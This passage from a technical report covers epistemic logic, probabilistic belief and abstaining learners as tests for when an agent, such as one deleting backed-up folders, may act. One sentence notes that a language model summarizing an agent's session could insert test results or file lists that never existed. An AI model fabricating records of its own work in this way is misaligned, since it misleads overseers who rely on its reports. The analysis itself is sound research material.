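This is true even in runs where nothing goes wrong for anyone.

Knowledge still obeys all the axioms of S5 here. Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, explains that the group kept the truth axiom by putting errors into the agents' local states rather than changing the logic. In their model, an extra participant called the environment controls everything the agents' programs don't decide. The environment has a fake version of each real event, and the fake leaves the same record in the agent's history as the real one. It can also make an agent record an action when the agent did nothing.

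The proof takes any run and any time t, and constructs a second run in which the agent has the same history at time t but nothing in that history took place. Philosophers call this scenario the brain in a vat. The construction goes as follows:

1. Start from the same initial state as in the original run.
2. In every round up to t, replace each event that the agent recorded with its fake counterpart. Replace each action that the agent recorded with a malfunction in which the agent does nothing but records the action.
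3. Keep all the other agents idle until t.
4. After t, let the run continue in any way the rules allow.

For an agent that checks a backup, the two runs might look like this:

| Round | Original run | Agent's record in both runs | Constructed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the tool finishes the backup | nothing | nothing happens |
| 2 | the agent reads "done" | "read 'done'" | the agent malfunctions; there is no such line |
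| 3 | the agent asks for a list of files | "asked for the list" | the agent malfunctions and sends nothing |
| 4 | the list arrives | "received the list" | the agent malfunctions; nobody sent a list |

The agent's history is the same in both runs after every round. The histories match at the start, and if they match after m rounds, they also match after m + 1, because a fake event leaves the same record as a real one.

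The constructed run also has to be possible. It contains only one faulty agent, which the limit f allows. The environment must be able to replace the agent's real events with any faulty ones, which Kuznets and colleagues call being gullible. It must also be able to delay the other agents without this counting as a fault, and every finite beginning of a run must have a permitted continuation. No message really arrives before t, so none arrives without a sender. The agent therefore can't rule out the constructed run, in which the event never happened and the agent is faulty, so it knows neither that the event happened nor that it is itself correct.

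A clock doesn't help. Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets, in *The Persistence of False Memory* (2020), extended the result to synchronous agents with perfect clocks.

An agent in this position still knows what is in its own history. It can sometimes discover that it is faulty by comparing the actions recorded there with its program. If the history contains a deletion that the program could never have ordered, something has gone wrong. But the agent can never discover that it is correct, because even a correct agent can't rule out the brain-in-a-vat scenario (Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid, *Fire!*, 2021).

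This result means that an agent running a knowledge-based program will never act if the guard requires it to know that an event happened. Fruzsa (2024) concludes in *Agents' Knowledge and Its Limits in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* that agents cannot attain ordinary knowledge in most cases of interest.

The theorem assumes that any record could be false, which isn't true of many agents with learned parts. If ordinary, reliable code reads the status line and a learned model only interprets it, the agent can know what the line contains. But a language model might also write the agent's record, for instance by summarizing a long session to save space. It could then insert a test result or a list of files that never existed, and the agent would be close to the one in the theorem.

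### Belief relative to correctness

The repair is to stop requiring the agent to rule out its own malfunction. Write c for "the agent is correct" and define:

*B p = K(c → p)*

The agent believes p, in this sense, if p is true in every indistinguishable world where the agent is correct. Kuznets traces the idea to work by Moses in 1988. Moses and Yoav Shoham gave axioms for it in 1993 under the name "belief as defeasible knowledge". This B is defined from K, so it depends on what the local state settles if the agent is correct, not on what a learned model treats as settled.

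Suppose the agent has recorded that the files in the folder match those in the backup. It can't know that the folder is backed up, because the record might be a false memory. But if a correct agent records a match only when the files match, then the folder is backed up in every world where the agent has this record and is correct. So B p is true, and the agent may delete the folder.

This test follows from the knowledge of preconditions principle. A faulty agent may do anything, so if an agent can be faulty, the designer can't demand that it never deletes a folder without a backup. The designer can demand only that, when the agent deletes a folder, the folder is backed up *if the agent is correct*. This makes c → p the necessary condition, and the principle turns it into K(c → p), which is B p.

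Correct agents then act as they would if they could never fail. In a context where the agent is always correct, B p and K p are the same. Adding runs that match the old ones until the agent malfunctions can make K p false where it was true, because the agent has more worlds to rule out. B p stays the same, because it ignores worlds where the agent is faulty. So a correct agent deletes the folder in the same cases as before, and there is a backup each time. A faulty agent might delete a folder that has no backup, but it might do that whatever its program tests.

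Closure still holds, because if c → p and c → (p → q) are true in every world the agent can't rule out, then so is c → q. Both introspection axioms still hold too, since the local state determines whether B p is true. The truth axiom now requires c, so p follows from c and B p together. The agent always believes that it is correct, because B c means K(c → c), and c → c is true in every world.

Consistency fails only when the agent has discovered that it is faulty. It is then correct in none of the worlds it considers possible, so it believes every statement and also its denial. Theorists can accept this because specifications for distributed systems usually place no demands on faulty agents. But it is dangerous in a program that deletes files, because the guard B(backed up) is true whenever the agent knows it is faulty. The designer can fix this by adding "not K(not c)" to the guard. The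 addition does not restrict a correct agent, because by the truth axiom a correct agent never knows that it is faulty.

### Hope and what a message is worth

Belief relative to correctness tells an agent when to act, but not what it can learn from another agent that may be lying. For this the group uses a weaker operator called *hope*:

*H p = c → B p*

An agent hopes p if it believes p or is faulty. Kuznets argues that this is exactly the content of a message p from that agent. Either the sender is correct and believes p, or it is faulty and the message carries no information.

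The three operators come apart in the folder example. Let p be "the folder is backed up", and suppose that the agent can distinguish worlds only by its record:

| World | Agent | Backed up? | Agent's record | K p | B p | H p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | yes | the files match | false | true | true |
| 2 | faulty | no | the files match | false | true | true |
| 3 | correct | no | the files differ | false | false | false |
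| 4 | faulty | no | the files differ | false | false | true |
| 5 | faulty | no | a deletion the program never orders | false | true | true |

The agent's record is the same in worlds 3 and 4, but H p is false in one and true in the other, so the agent can't test for hope directly. A program with H p as its guard would have to test B p instead. This makes no difference for a correct agent, because H p and B p then always have the same truth value.

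| Property | Knowledge (K) | Belief relative to correctness (B) | Hope (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | yes | yes | yes |
| Truth | always | if the agent is correct | if the agent is correct |
| Consistency | always | unless the agent knows it is faulty | only if the agent is correct |
| Positive introspection | yes | yes | yes |
| Negative introspection | yes | yes | yes |
| Settled by the agent's local state | yes | yes | no |

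The early axioms for hope included H c, where c means that the agent is correct. Logicians can normally replace a symbol like c with any statement, but doing so here would make the agent hope everything. *A New Hope* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets, 2022) removed this problem by defining c as "not H(false)". This works because a faulty agent hopes everything, including contradictions, while a correct agent never hopes a contradiction. In terms of possible worlds, hope connects two worlds if the agent cannot tell them apart and is correct in both. These connections are symmetric and transitive, but a world where the agent is faulty has no connection even to itself, so the truth axiom fails there.

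Kuznets can use hope to derive a well-known rule for unreliable networks. If at most f agents are faulty and f + 1 different agents send the message p, then at least one of them is correct, so p is true. The problem is harder when news passes through intermediaries. Kuznets and colleagues prove that a correct agent can hope that an event occurred only if a chain of messages leads from the event to the agent, and every agent in the chain was still correct when it passed the news on. Because the agent can't tell who is faulty, such a chain must exist in every run that the agent can't rule out and in which it is correct, not just in the actual run.

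Fruzsa applies hope to a coordination problem in which either all correct agents must fire or none may, and they may fire only if one of them has observed a start signal. She finds that any solution depends on a group version of hope.

### Can "correct" mean that the model is right on this input?

A network that misreads a screenshot is usually not faulty in the sense used so far, because its hardware works and it computes exactly what its weights specify. If "correct" keeps its old meaning, the agent is correct in situation 3 of the screenshot example, where the verdict is "yes" and there is no backup. An agent that sees only the verdict then never believes that the folder is backed up, so the repair doesn't help. One could instead redefine c to mean that the model is right on this input.

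Nobody can observe this when the agent has to act, but the test K(c → p) is designed for conditions the agent can't observe, such as a byzantine agent's own correctness. The designer has to establish only that p is true if c is.

The conditional becomes too easy to establish. If the verdict is "backed up" and c means that the verdict is true, then c → p is true in every world with that verdict, however bad the network is. So B p is true whenever the network outputs p, even if it chooses its verdicts by tossing a coin. The designer can guarantee only that the folder is backed up if the network is right that it is backed up.

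The best reply is to choose a c that doesn't mention p but still lets the designer argue for p. For the screenshot reader, c might be "the window shows one of the forty messages in the tool's manual, in the standard font and size". The designer can run the network on all forty images and check each verdict. If the verdicts are right and the tool's messages are reliable, then c → p is true in every world where the verdict is "yes". This test has some content, because a bad network would fail it. The agent may still be unable to tell whether c is true, for example after an update adds a new message. But the designer can study how often c fails without determining whether each folder is backed up. If the agent can check c itself, perhaps by comparing the image with the forty stored ones, it can know, rather than only believe, that the folder is backed up.

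Such a condition doesn't have to be all or nothing. Kuznets generalizes hope to an operator called *creed*, which allows for several types of speaker. The listener works out what a message would mean from each type and combines the results. He illustrates this with Raymond Smullyan's puzzle about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. One islander says of himself and a companion, "At least one of us two is a knave." If he were a knave, his statement would be true, but knaves always lie. So he is a knight, and his companion is a knave. A designer could treat a learned reader in the same way, with types that depend on the input. If the window is in English, a "yes" might mean that the folder is backed up, while in another language it might mean only that the window contains a word resembling "done".

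The reply still doesn't give the designer the limit f. Distributed systems can exempt faulty agents from their specifications because enough other agents are assumed to remain correct. An agent tidying a disk alone has no others to outvote it, and if c is false, the folder may be lost. Adding models would help only if some of them are right whenever the rest are wrong. Networks trained on similar data may well all misread the same screenshot, and in that case the designer can't safely assume any f smaller than the number of networks.

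## Testing degree of belief instead of knowledge

Belief relative to correctness still requires p to be true in every world where the agent is correct and its local state is the same. Many sensors can't meet this standard, because even when they work perfectly they give slightly different readings of the same thing. An engineer using such a sensor estimates how likely a conclusion is given a reading, and takes another reading if it isn't likely enough. A guard can likewise test whether the agent's degree of belief in a statement, the probability the agent gives it in its local state, is high enough.

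*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 1999) gives an example of the information lost by testing only for knowledge. A sensor can be wrong by at most 2 units, and several readings all fall between 2.8 and 3.1. The agent then knows only that the true value is between 1.1 and 4.8, and a hundred more readings of 3 would not narrow this range. But after those readings, the agent could reasonably be fairly sure that the value is close to 3.

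The folder agent has the same problem. If a false "done" is possible even once in a million backups, the agent never deletes anything and the disk fills up, which also does harm.

### Updating belief after a noisy reading

Bacchus and colleagues work in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. A situation is a history of actions from some starting point. The agent gives a weight to each situation it considers possible, and its degree of belief in p is the weight of the situations where p is true, divided by the total weight. The weights change as follows:

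1. The agent reads a sensor. It sees the number on the display but not the true value, so several different events would look the same to it.
2. For each situation, the designer has specified how likely that reading is if the situation is actual.
3. The agent multiplies the old weight of each situation by this likelihood.
4. It divides by the new total, so that its degrees of belief add up to 1.

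If the reading depends only on the true value t, and taking it changes nothing else, the result is Bayes' rule:

*new belief in t = old belief in t × chance of this reading if t is true ÷ the sum of the same product over all possible values*

In one example, a robot thinks it is probably at position 10. Its sensor shows the true position half the time, a position one unit too high a quarter of the time, and a position one unit too low a quarter of the time. The sensor shows 11 twice.

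| Position | Belief at the start | Chance of reading 11 there | Belief after one 11 | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4/7 | 4/9 |
| 11 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2/7 | 4/9 |
| 12 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/9 |

After one reading of 11, the robot still thinks 10 is the most likely position, because it started with a strong belief in 10. After two readings, 10 and 11 are equally likely.

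Bacchus and colleagues distinguish full belief from knowledge. Suppose all the robot knows about its sensor is that it is never wrong by more than 2 units. After reading 11, the robot knows that it isn't at 8. It doesn't know that it isn't at 9, although its degree of belief in being at 9 is zero. So even a guard that requires a degree of belief of 1 is weaker than a knowledge test.

Movement is noisy too. When the robot tries to move one unit, it may move none or two, so its belief spreads over more positions. In the same example, its belief in the most likely position falls from 0.62 to 0.33 after it tries to step forward and then back, and one more reading raises this to 0.58. These calculations add up separate weights, so they can't handle a quantity that varies continuously. Belle and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical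 Systems*, replace the sums with integrals. If a robot's distance from a wall could equally well be anything from 2 to 12 units, this correctly gives a belief of 0.7 that the distance is below 9.

The likelihoods have to describe how the reading comes about. Bacchus and colleagues imagine an agent that can see whether there is a book in a room only if the light is on. At first, it considers all four combinations of book and light equally likely. If it then sees the book, it should be certain that the light is on, but updating only on the fact that there is a book would leave that probability at one half. Similarly, an agent that reads "done" should update on the fact that the word appears in the line, which can happen without a finished backup.

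### The folder in numbers

Suppose that 98% of backups succeed, and that the line shows "done" after every successful backup and after 25% of failed ones. Out of 10,000 folders, 9,800 are backed up and 200 aren't, and 50 of those 200 show "done". So 9,850 folders show "done", and 9,800 of them are backed up. When an agent reads "done", its degree of belief that the folder is backed up should be 9,800/9,850, or about 0.9949.

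The designer wants no more than one deletion in a thousand to destroy unsaved data, so the guard is:

```
do forever
    if B(backed up) ≥ 0.999                then delete the folder
    else if another report is available    then read it
end
```

Here B(backed up) is a number, the agent's degree of belief. Odds make it easy to see how many reports the agent needs. The starting odds are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. A "done" is four times as likely after a success as after a failure, so each independent "done" multiplies the odds by 4.

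| Independent reports of "done" | Odds that the folder is backed up | Degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 to 1 | 0.9800 |
| 1 | 196 to 1 | 0.9949 |
| 2 | 784 to 1 | 0.9987 |
| 3 | 3,136 to 1 | 0.9997 |

The agent needs three reports that a backup succeeded. About 3 of the 200 failed backups would be falsely reported as successful all three times, so only about 3 in 9,803 deletions would go wrong.

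But the reports have to be independent, meaning that one false "done" after a failed backup doesn't make another more likely. If the agent reads the same status line three times, the second and third readings add no information, and its degree of belief should stay at 0.9949. An agent that multiplies the odds by 4 each time will instead reach 0.9997. Bacchus and colleagues note that a designer can make the chance of a reading depend on earlier readings, but the designer has to notice the connection first.

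The likelihoods also have to be right. Suppose a learned model puts the rate of false "done" lines at 1% when the true rate is 25%. It then treats one "done" as multiplying the odds by 100, which gives 4,900 to 1, or a degree of belief of 0.9998, so the agent deletes after a single reading. Of its 9,850 deletions, 50 destroy unsaved data. That rate, 0.51%, is five times what the designer allowed and about 25 times what the model's figure implies. Because the agent applied Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong number, it would have to find out what happened to the folders to discover the mistake; checking its arithmetic would not reveal it.

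### Programs with belief in their guards

Laverny and Lang (2005), in *From Knowledge-Based Programs to Graded Belief-Based Programs, Part I*, write programs whose guards test the strength of a belief. One of their examples is a traveller looking for a railway station, which is either to the right or to the left:

```
while not B2(right) and not B2(left)   do ask someone
if B2(right)   then go right   else go left
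```

B2 means belief of strength 2, where strengths are ranks, not probabilities. A normal world has rank 0, an exceptional one rank 1, a doubly exceptional one rank 2, and an impossible one infinite rank. The traveller believes p with strength 2 if every world where p is false has rank 2 or more, and belief of infinite strength is knowledge.

A pedestrian who answers "right" without hesitation gives the traveller a belief of strength 2, while a hesitant answer gives strength 1. Strengths add when answers agree and cancel when they conflict. So two hesitant answers of "right" are enough, but a hesitant "right" followed by a hesitant "left" returns the strength to 0. If the answers keep conflicting, the program never stops. Adding strengths also assumes that the pedestrians haven't listened to one another, the same condition the three status reports had to meet.

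Ranks are useful when a designer can say that an error is exceptional but can't say how often it happens. However, they don't show how small risks build up. In another example from Laverny and Lang, a cook takes eggs from a box, smells each one and breaks the ones it believes are good into a bowl. The cook believes with strength 2 that an egg that passes the test is good. With two such eggs in the bowl, it also believes with strength 2 that both are good, because a belief in several things together is as strong as the weakest of the individual beliefs. By contrast, if each egg had a 1% chance of being rotten, a bowl of a hundred would have a 63% chance of containing at least one rotten egg. Ranks therefore keep closure, which probability thresholds lose, but they can make a long list of fairly safe assumptions look safer than it is.

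A knowledge-based program may have no implementation, but Laverny and Lang note that a belief-based program always has at least one possible execution. The agent works out its beliefs from its starting beliefs and what it has observed, so the guards don't depend on which other runs are possible. Like knowledge-based plans, belief-based programs can be exponentially shorter than an ordinary plan but take more work to run. Evaluating a guard is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

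Belle and Levesque developed belief programs that use probabilities. They extend GOLOG, a language for controlling robots. As Belle (2020) explains in *Logic, Probability and Action*, GOLOG has ordinary loops and conditions, but its basic instructions are actions that a logical theory describes. Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, illustrate these programs with a robot looking for coffee, which is at position 2:

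```
while B(at the coffee) < 1
    while not confident enough of position   do sense for coffee
    try to move 1 unit east
```

The robot believes it starts at position 0 or 1, with equal probability. When it tries to move one unit, it stays where it is half the time. It believes its sensor is perfect, but the sensor actually detects the coffee only 80% of the time at position 2, and falsely reports coffee 10% of the time at positions 1 and 3.

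Suppose the robot actually starts at 0 and tries to move once. It is now at 0 or 1, so it can't be at the coffee. If it is at 1, there is a 10% chance that the sensor reports coffee. The robot thinks this can only happen at position 2, so it becomes certain that it has arrived and stops looking. The move succeeds half the time, so the chance that it moves and then gets this false report is 5%. The robot's false belief meets even the strictest possible threshold, a degree of belief of 1. Liu and Lakemeyer can describe this error because they model how the sensor actually works separately from how the robot believes it works.

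It would help to check such programs in advance. Liu and Lakemeyer give a language for the properties a designer might want to check, such as whether the robot will almost certainly become convinced at some point that it has reached the coffee. They prove that the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every program and property. It remains undecidable even if the effects of actions don't depend on the state of the world. It is also undecidable if the likelihoods don't depend on the state, which rules out sensing, but the effects may depend on it in a limited way. The case where neither depends on the state is open.

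Their proof uses probabilistic automata, simple machines that move between states at random as they read letters. No algorithm can always determine whether some word gives such a machine at least a certain chance of ending in an accepting state, and belief programs can simulate these machines. A general verifier of the kind that exists for some knowledge-based programs is therefore impossible for belief programs. A designer can still check a particular program, as we just did by hand with the folder rule, and Liu and Lakemeyer describe a special case in which verification is decidable.

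### What a success rate implies about belief

A designer often cares about a success rate, for example that 99% of deleted folders have a backup. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, ask what such a rate implies about the agent's beliefs when it acts. Their theorem is the probabilistic counterpart of the knowledge of preconditions principle.

They define the agent's degree of belief in p as the probability, taken from the system itself, that p is true given the agent's local state. They assume that there are finitely many runs, every chance event has a definite probability, agents know the time, and the agent performs the action at most once per run. They also assume an independence condition, under which p is equally likely whether or not the agent performs the action, among the runs that pass through a given local state.

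*Theorem: under this condition, the probability that p is true when the agent acts equals the agent's average degree of belief in p when it acts.*

The proof is short:

1. Sort the runs in which the agent acts by its local state when it does so. Each run falls into exactly one group, because the agent acts only once.
2. Within a group, the independence condition makes the probability of p equal to the agent's degree of belief in that local state.
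3. The overall probability of p is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the probability of each group. This is the agent's average degree of belief when it acts.

The independence condition holds whenever the local state determines whether the agent acts. Even if the agent decides at random, the condition also holds when p depends only on what has happened so far, as with "the folder is backed up". It can fail when p is about the action. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and p is the statement that it isn't performing the first one. When the agent performs the first action, its belief in p is one half, but p is always false.

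Zamir and Moses illustrate the theorem with Alice and Bob, who are supposed to fire at the same time. Each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. When Alice has the signal to go, she sends Bob two messages. If Bob gets at least one, he answers "yes" and prepares to fire; otherwise he answers "no" and holds fire. Alice then fires regardless of what she hears.

| What Alice hears | Probability | Her belief that Bob is firing |
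|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "no" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 |

Both fire with probability 0.99, because Bob misses both messages only 1% of the time. Alice's average degree of belief that Bob will fire is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0, which is also 0.99. But in 0.9% of these runs, Alice fires although she is certain that Bob won't. So an agent can have a good success rate without having good reason for each action. If Alice doesn't fire when she hears "no", the probability that Bob fires when she fires rises to 0.99/0.991, or 0.99899.

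If an agent acts only when its belief is at least 0.99, the theorem implies that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. But an agent can succeed 99% of the time even though its belief almost never reaches 0.99. For example, suppose that 99% of folders are backed up, and that 1% of all folders carry a certificate proving that they are. An agent that deletes every folder has a belief of 1 that a folder is backed up if it has a certificate, and a belief of about 0.9899 if it doesn't. Its average belief is 0.99, but its belief reaches 0.99 in only 1% of deletions. Zamir and Moses show that this share can be arbitrarily small.

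They do find a guarantee for a slightly lower threshold:

*If p is true in at least 1 − e² of the runs where the agent acts, then its belief in p is at least 1 − e in at least a share 1 − e of those runs.*

To see why, suppose the agent's doubt is the gap between its belief and 1. By the theorem, its average doubt when it acts is at most e². If its doubt were greater than e in more than a share e of the runs where it acts, the average would be greater than e × e. For a success rate of 99%, e is 0.1, so the agent's belief must be at least 0.9 in at least 90% of those runs. For a success rate of 99.99%, it must be at least 0.99 in at least 99% of those runs. The title of their paper means that when the agent acts, it probably knows, at least approximately, that the condition holds.

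The degree of belief in the theorem is the true probability given the local state, which may differ greatly from a learned model's stated confidence. The model that estimates the rate of false "done" lines at 1% has a confidence of 0.9998 when it deletes, but the theorem's degree of belief is 0.9949, which matches the success rate. The coffee robot is certain that it has arrived when the true probability is zero. A guard on stated confidence therefore guarantees a success rate only if the condition is true as often as the model's confidence implies, and this has to be measured.

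### The case for acting only on knowledge

Some philosophers think high probability is the wrong thing to test, even when the probability is correct. In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue that we should treat a statement as a reason for acting only if we know it. They point to how people criticize one another. If a woman follows a hunch down the wrong street and makes her friend miss dinner, the friend can fairly complain that she didn't *know* the restaurant was there.

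Lotteries are the standard example. Suppose you hold one of 10,000 tickets for a single prize of $5,000, and someone offers you a cent for it. You might reason that your ticket will lose, that a losing ticket is worth nothing, and that you should therefore take the cent. This is clearly bad reasoning, although the ticket will lose with probability 0.9999. On Hawthorne and Stanley's account, it is bad because you don't know that the ticket will lose, so you can't use this as a premise. You don't know it under the possible-worlds definition either, because you can't rule out the world in which your ticket wins.

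A belief threshold can lead an agent to reason like the ticket holder. If 99.95% of backups succeeded, an agent with a threshold of 0.999 could delete every folder without checking any status lines. It would meet the designer's target but have no information about any particular folder.

Against the principle, Jessica Brown (2008) argues that knowledge isn't always enough for action. In her example, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the left kidney, then checks the notes before operating in the afternoon. She already knows which kidney to remove, but she shouldn't start without checking, because a mistake would be terrible. Mikkel Gerken, in *Warrant and Action* (2011), argues that knowledge isn't always necessary either. Suppose someone glances at a normally reliable clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and leaves for her train. She doesn't know what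 time it is, since she is right only by luck, but she acts reasonably. Gerken proposes that an agent needs warrant for its belief, and that the amount needed depends on the situation.

The surgeon is a counterexample only if she can know something that she might have got wrong, as the ordinary use of "know" allows. Under this report's definition of K, she knows which kidney is diseased only if she has ruled out every world in which it is the other one, so if checking the notes could reveal a mistake, she doesn't yet know. Brown's example therefore shows that a guard is too weak if it uses the everyday standard for knowledge, but not that a guard with K is too weak. The everyday standard is probably closer than K to what a learned model picks up from the way people talk.

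### Letting the stakes set the threshold

Decision theorists have a simpler account of all these cases. An agent should choose the action with the best expected result, and how much certainty it needs depends on what it could gain or lose. Suppose that deleting a backed-up folder gains G, deleting one that isn't backed up loses L, and keeping the folder gains and loses nothing. If the agent's degree of belief is b, deletion is worthwhile on average when

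*b × G > (1 − b) × L, which means that b > L / (L + G).*

In terms of odds, the agent should delete when the odds that the folder is backed up are greater than L/G. Here is how many independent reports of "done" it needs with the rates used above:

| Contents of the folder | Loss compared with gain | Threshold | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the agent can download again | 10 times | 0.909 | none |
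| Drafts | 100 times | 0.990 | 1 |
| Photographs | 500 times | 0.998 | 2 |
| Company accounts | 1,000 times | 0.999 | 3 |

This account explains the lottery without mentioning knowledge. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so selling it for one cent is a bad deal. The mistake was to treat a probability of 0.9999 as 1. The account also explains why the surgeon should spend a minute checking the notes to avoid even a tiny chance of a terrible mistake. The law similarly varies its standard of proof. Zamir and Moses note that a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while British civil courts decide on a "balance of probabilities".

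The account needs accurate probabilities, especially when the stakes are high. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one deletion in 1,000 goes wrong, a designer needs about 3,000 test deletions without an error, and to show the same for one in 100,000, about 300,000. Belle and Levesque quote an old objection from John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who developed the situation calculus, that the information needed to assign probabilities "is not ordinarily available".

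One answer is to use a range of probabilities. Bacchus and colleagues' system lets a designer state only what is known about the probabilities, even if many distributions fit it. Suppose tests show only that the rate of false "done" lines is between 1% and 25%. After one "done", the right degree of belief could be anything from 0.9949 to 0.9998. A cautious guard would require it to be at least 0.999 for every rate in the range, so the agent would wait for three independent reports.

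Hawthorne and Stanley can accept this guard, because a person who doesn't know p can still know that p is very probable and act on that. But the guard is still a knowledge test, now about a probability, and it relies on the truth axiom. If the real rate of false "done" lines is 40%, three reports justify a degree of belief of only 0.9987, and the agent deletes folders it should have kept.

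## Acting only where the data settle the question

A guard that has to hold for every error rate in a range depends on the range being right. The designer of the folder agent had to supply that range, but a learner can work one out from its own data. It starts with a set of candidate hypotheses, discards those that the data contradict, and answers only where all the remaining ones give the same answer; otherwise it abstains and asks. Most learned models instead use one hypothesis that fits the data, even where another fits equally well and gives the opposite answer.

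The set of hypotheses that the learner starts with is its hypothesis class. The ones that fit all the data so far form the version space, which gives a definition of knowledge:

*K p is true exactly when p is true under every hypothesis in the version space.*

This is the possible-worlds definition again, with hypotheses as the worlds and the data as part of the agent's local state. Closure therefore holds, as it does for any set of worlds.

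The truth axiom requires that the true hypothesis is in the class and that the data have no noise, so every label is correct. Correct labels never contradict the true hypothesis, so it stays in the version space, just as the actual world must stay among the possible worlds.

A learner that meets these assumptions cannot make a confident error, even if an opponent chooses the cases. It does not need accurate probabilities. The guarantee covers each action, whereas a belief threshold controls only the average rate of wrong actions.

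### A fan with one unknown boundary

Suppose an agent sets the speed of a cooling fan to a number between 0 and 1. When engineers tested the machine, it overheated at speeds of 0.2 and 0.4 and stayed cool at 0.7 and 0.9. The agent assumes that more cooling never does harm, so a speed is safe exactly when it is at or above some boundary b. Each value of b is one hypothesis, and the tests rule out every value except those above 0.4 and up to 0.7.

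- At 0.8, the fan is safe for every remaining value of b. The agent knows this and may run it.
- At 0.5, the fan is safe if b is 0.45 and unsafe if b is 0.6. The agent doesn't know which, so it asks.

The agent also knows that if 0.5 is safe, 0.6 is safe too. If an engineer confirms that 0.5 is safe, the agent knows by closure that 0.6 is safe and doesn't need to ask again.

The undecided region lies between 0.4 and 0.7. How fast it shrinks depends on where the next speeds come from. If the agent can choose which speed to ask about, it should ask about the midpoint, because either answer halves the region. After k questions the width is 0.3/2^k, which falls below 0.001 at the ninth question. Choosing speeds this way works only if somebody can answer without running the fan.

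Suppose instead that users request speeds at random, independently and always from the same distribution, and that the agent has labels for m of them. The next speed is undecided only if it lies between the highest unsafe speed and the lowest safe speed seen so far. It is then itself the highest unsafe or the lowest safe speed among all m + 1. At most two of the m + 1 speeds fit that description, and each speed is equally likely to have come last. So

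*the chance that the next speed is undecided is at most 2/(m + 1).*

That chance is 2% after 99 labels and 0.2% after 999. The agent can skip the labels for speeds it already knows about, since they wouldn't narrow the version space. Adding up the chances shows that an agent that starts with no data asks, on average, fewer than 14 times in the first thousand requests and fewer than 28 times in the first million.

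*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) reports a general result with the same logarithmic growth. The result depends on the star number s of a class of hypotheses. This is the largest number of cases for which, starting from some hypothesis in the class, switching to another can change the answer on any one case without changing it on the others. If s is finite, a learner that never errs needs to abstain at most about s log T times in T random cases. If s is infinite, no such bound holds for every distribution. For a single boundary, s is 2, because only the highest unsafe speed and the lowest safe speed can change sides without another case changing too.

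An opponent can make the agent ask far more questions. If speeds come in steps of 0.001, 300 possible boundaries remain. The opponent requests 0.401, then 0.402, and so on. Each time, the answer "unsafe" removes just one boundary, so the agent may have to ask 299 times.

### What the agent has to assume

Now suppose that the fan shakes itself apart at speeds from 0.78 to 0.82. No hypothesis in the class describes this, but the results of all four tests fit the class. The agent believes it knows that 0.8 is safe, runs the fan at that speed, and breaks it. More questions wouldn't have helped, because the agent only asks about speeds between 0.4 and 0.7.

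A wider class would have included the truth, but the agent would then know less from the same four tests:

| What the agent assumes about the safe speeds | At 0.5 | At 0.8 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have one lower boundary | undecided | safe | safe |
| They have a lower and an upper boundary | undecided | safe | undecided |
| They could be any set of speeds | undecided | undecided | undecided |

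Only the last row allows for the vibration, but it leaves the agent knowing nothing about speeds that engineers haven't tried. The main difficulty with this approach is that each hypothesis the designer adds makes the truth axiom less likely to fail but can only reduce what the agent knows.

Noise causes a different problem, because one wrong label can make the agent discard the correct hypothesis. Suppose the boundary is really at 0.6 and an engineer records 0.5 as safe by mistake. The agent discards every boundary above 0.5, including the right one, and then runs the fan at 0.55, which is unsafe. A more tolerant learner would drop a hypothesis only when it makes clearly more errors than the best one on a batch of data. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) analyses such a learner for a single boundary, with labels that flip at random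 less than half the time. Leaving aside the terms that depend on the noise, the expected number of wrong answers stays below a fixed limit however long the learner runs, and the number of abstentions grows like log² T. The learner can still give wrong answers, so the truth axiom no longer holds with certainty.

### From reliable learning to selective classification

A learner can avoid errors by never answering, so a useful definition must also limit abstention. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) call a learner reliable if the program it produces outputs "yes" or "no" only when that answer is right, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They call the learner "probably almost always useful" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its program outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of cases.

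Their learner builds complicated concepts out of simple ones. To learn who counts as a taxpayer's dependent, it first learns "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college" from a teacher's examples, then learns the combinations. For each concept, it keeps every formula that fits the examples. To learn a later concept, it uses only examples on which all the formulas for each earlier concept give the same value. That value must be right, because the right formula is one of them.

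If there are l concepts and K possible formulas for each, one round of teaching needs about

*m = (1/ε′) × (ln K + ln(1/δ′)) usable examples, with ε′ = ε/(lK) and δ′ = δ/l.*

A formula that is wrong on more than a fraction ε′ of cases fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε′)^m. With this m, the chance that any such formula remains is at most δ′ per round. The remaining formulas can then disagree on at most l × K × ε′ = ε of all cases. One of those cases might be an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. The learner can trace its "I don't know" to a particular simpler concept and ask the teacher for more examples of it.

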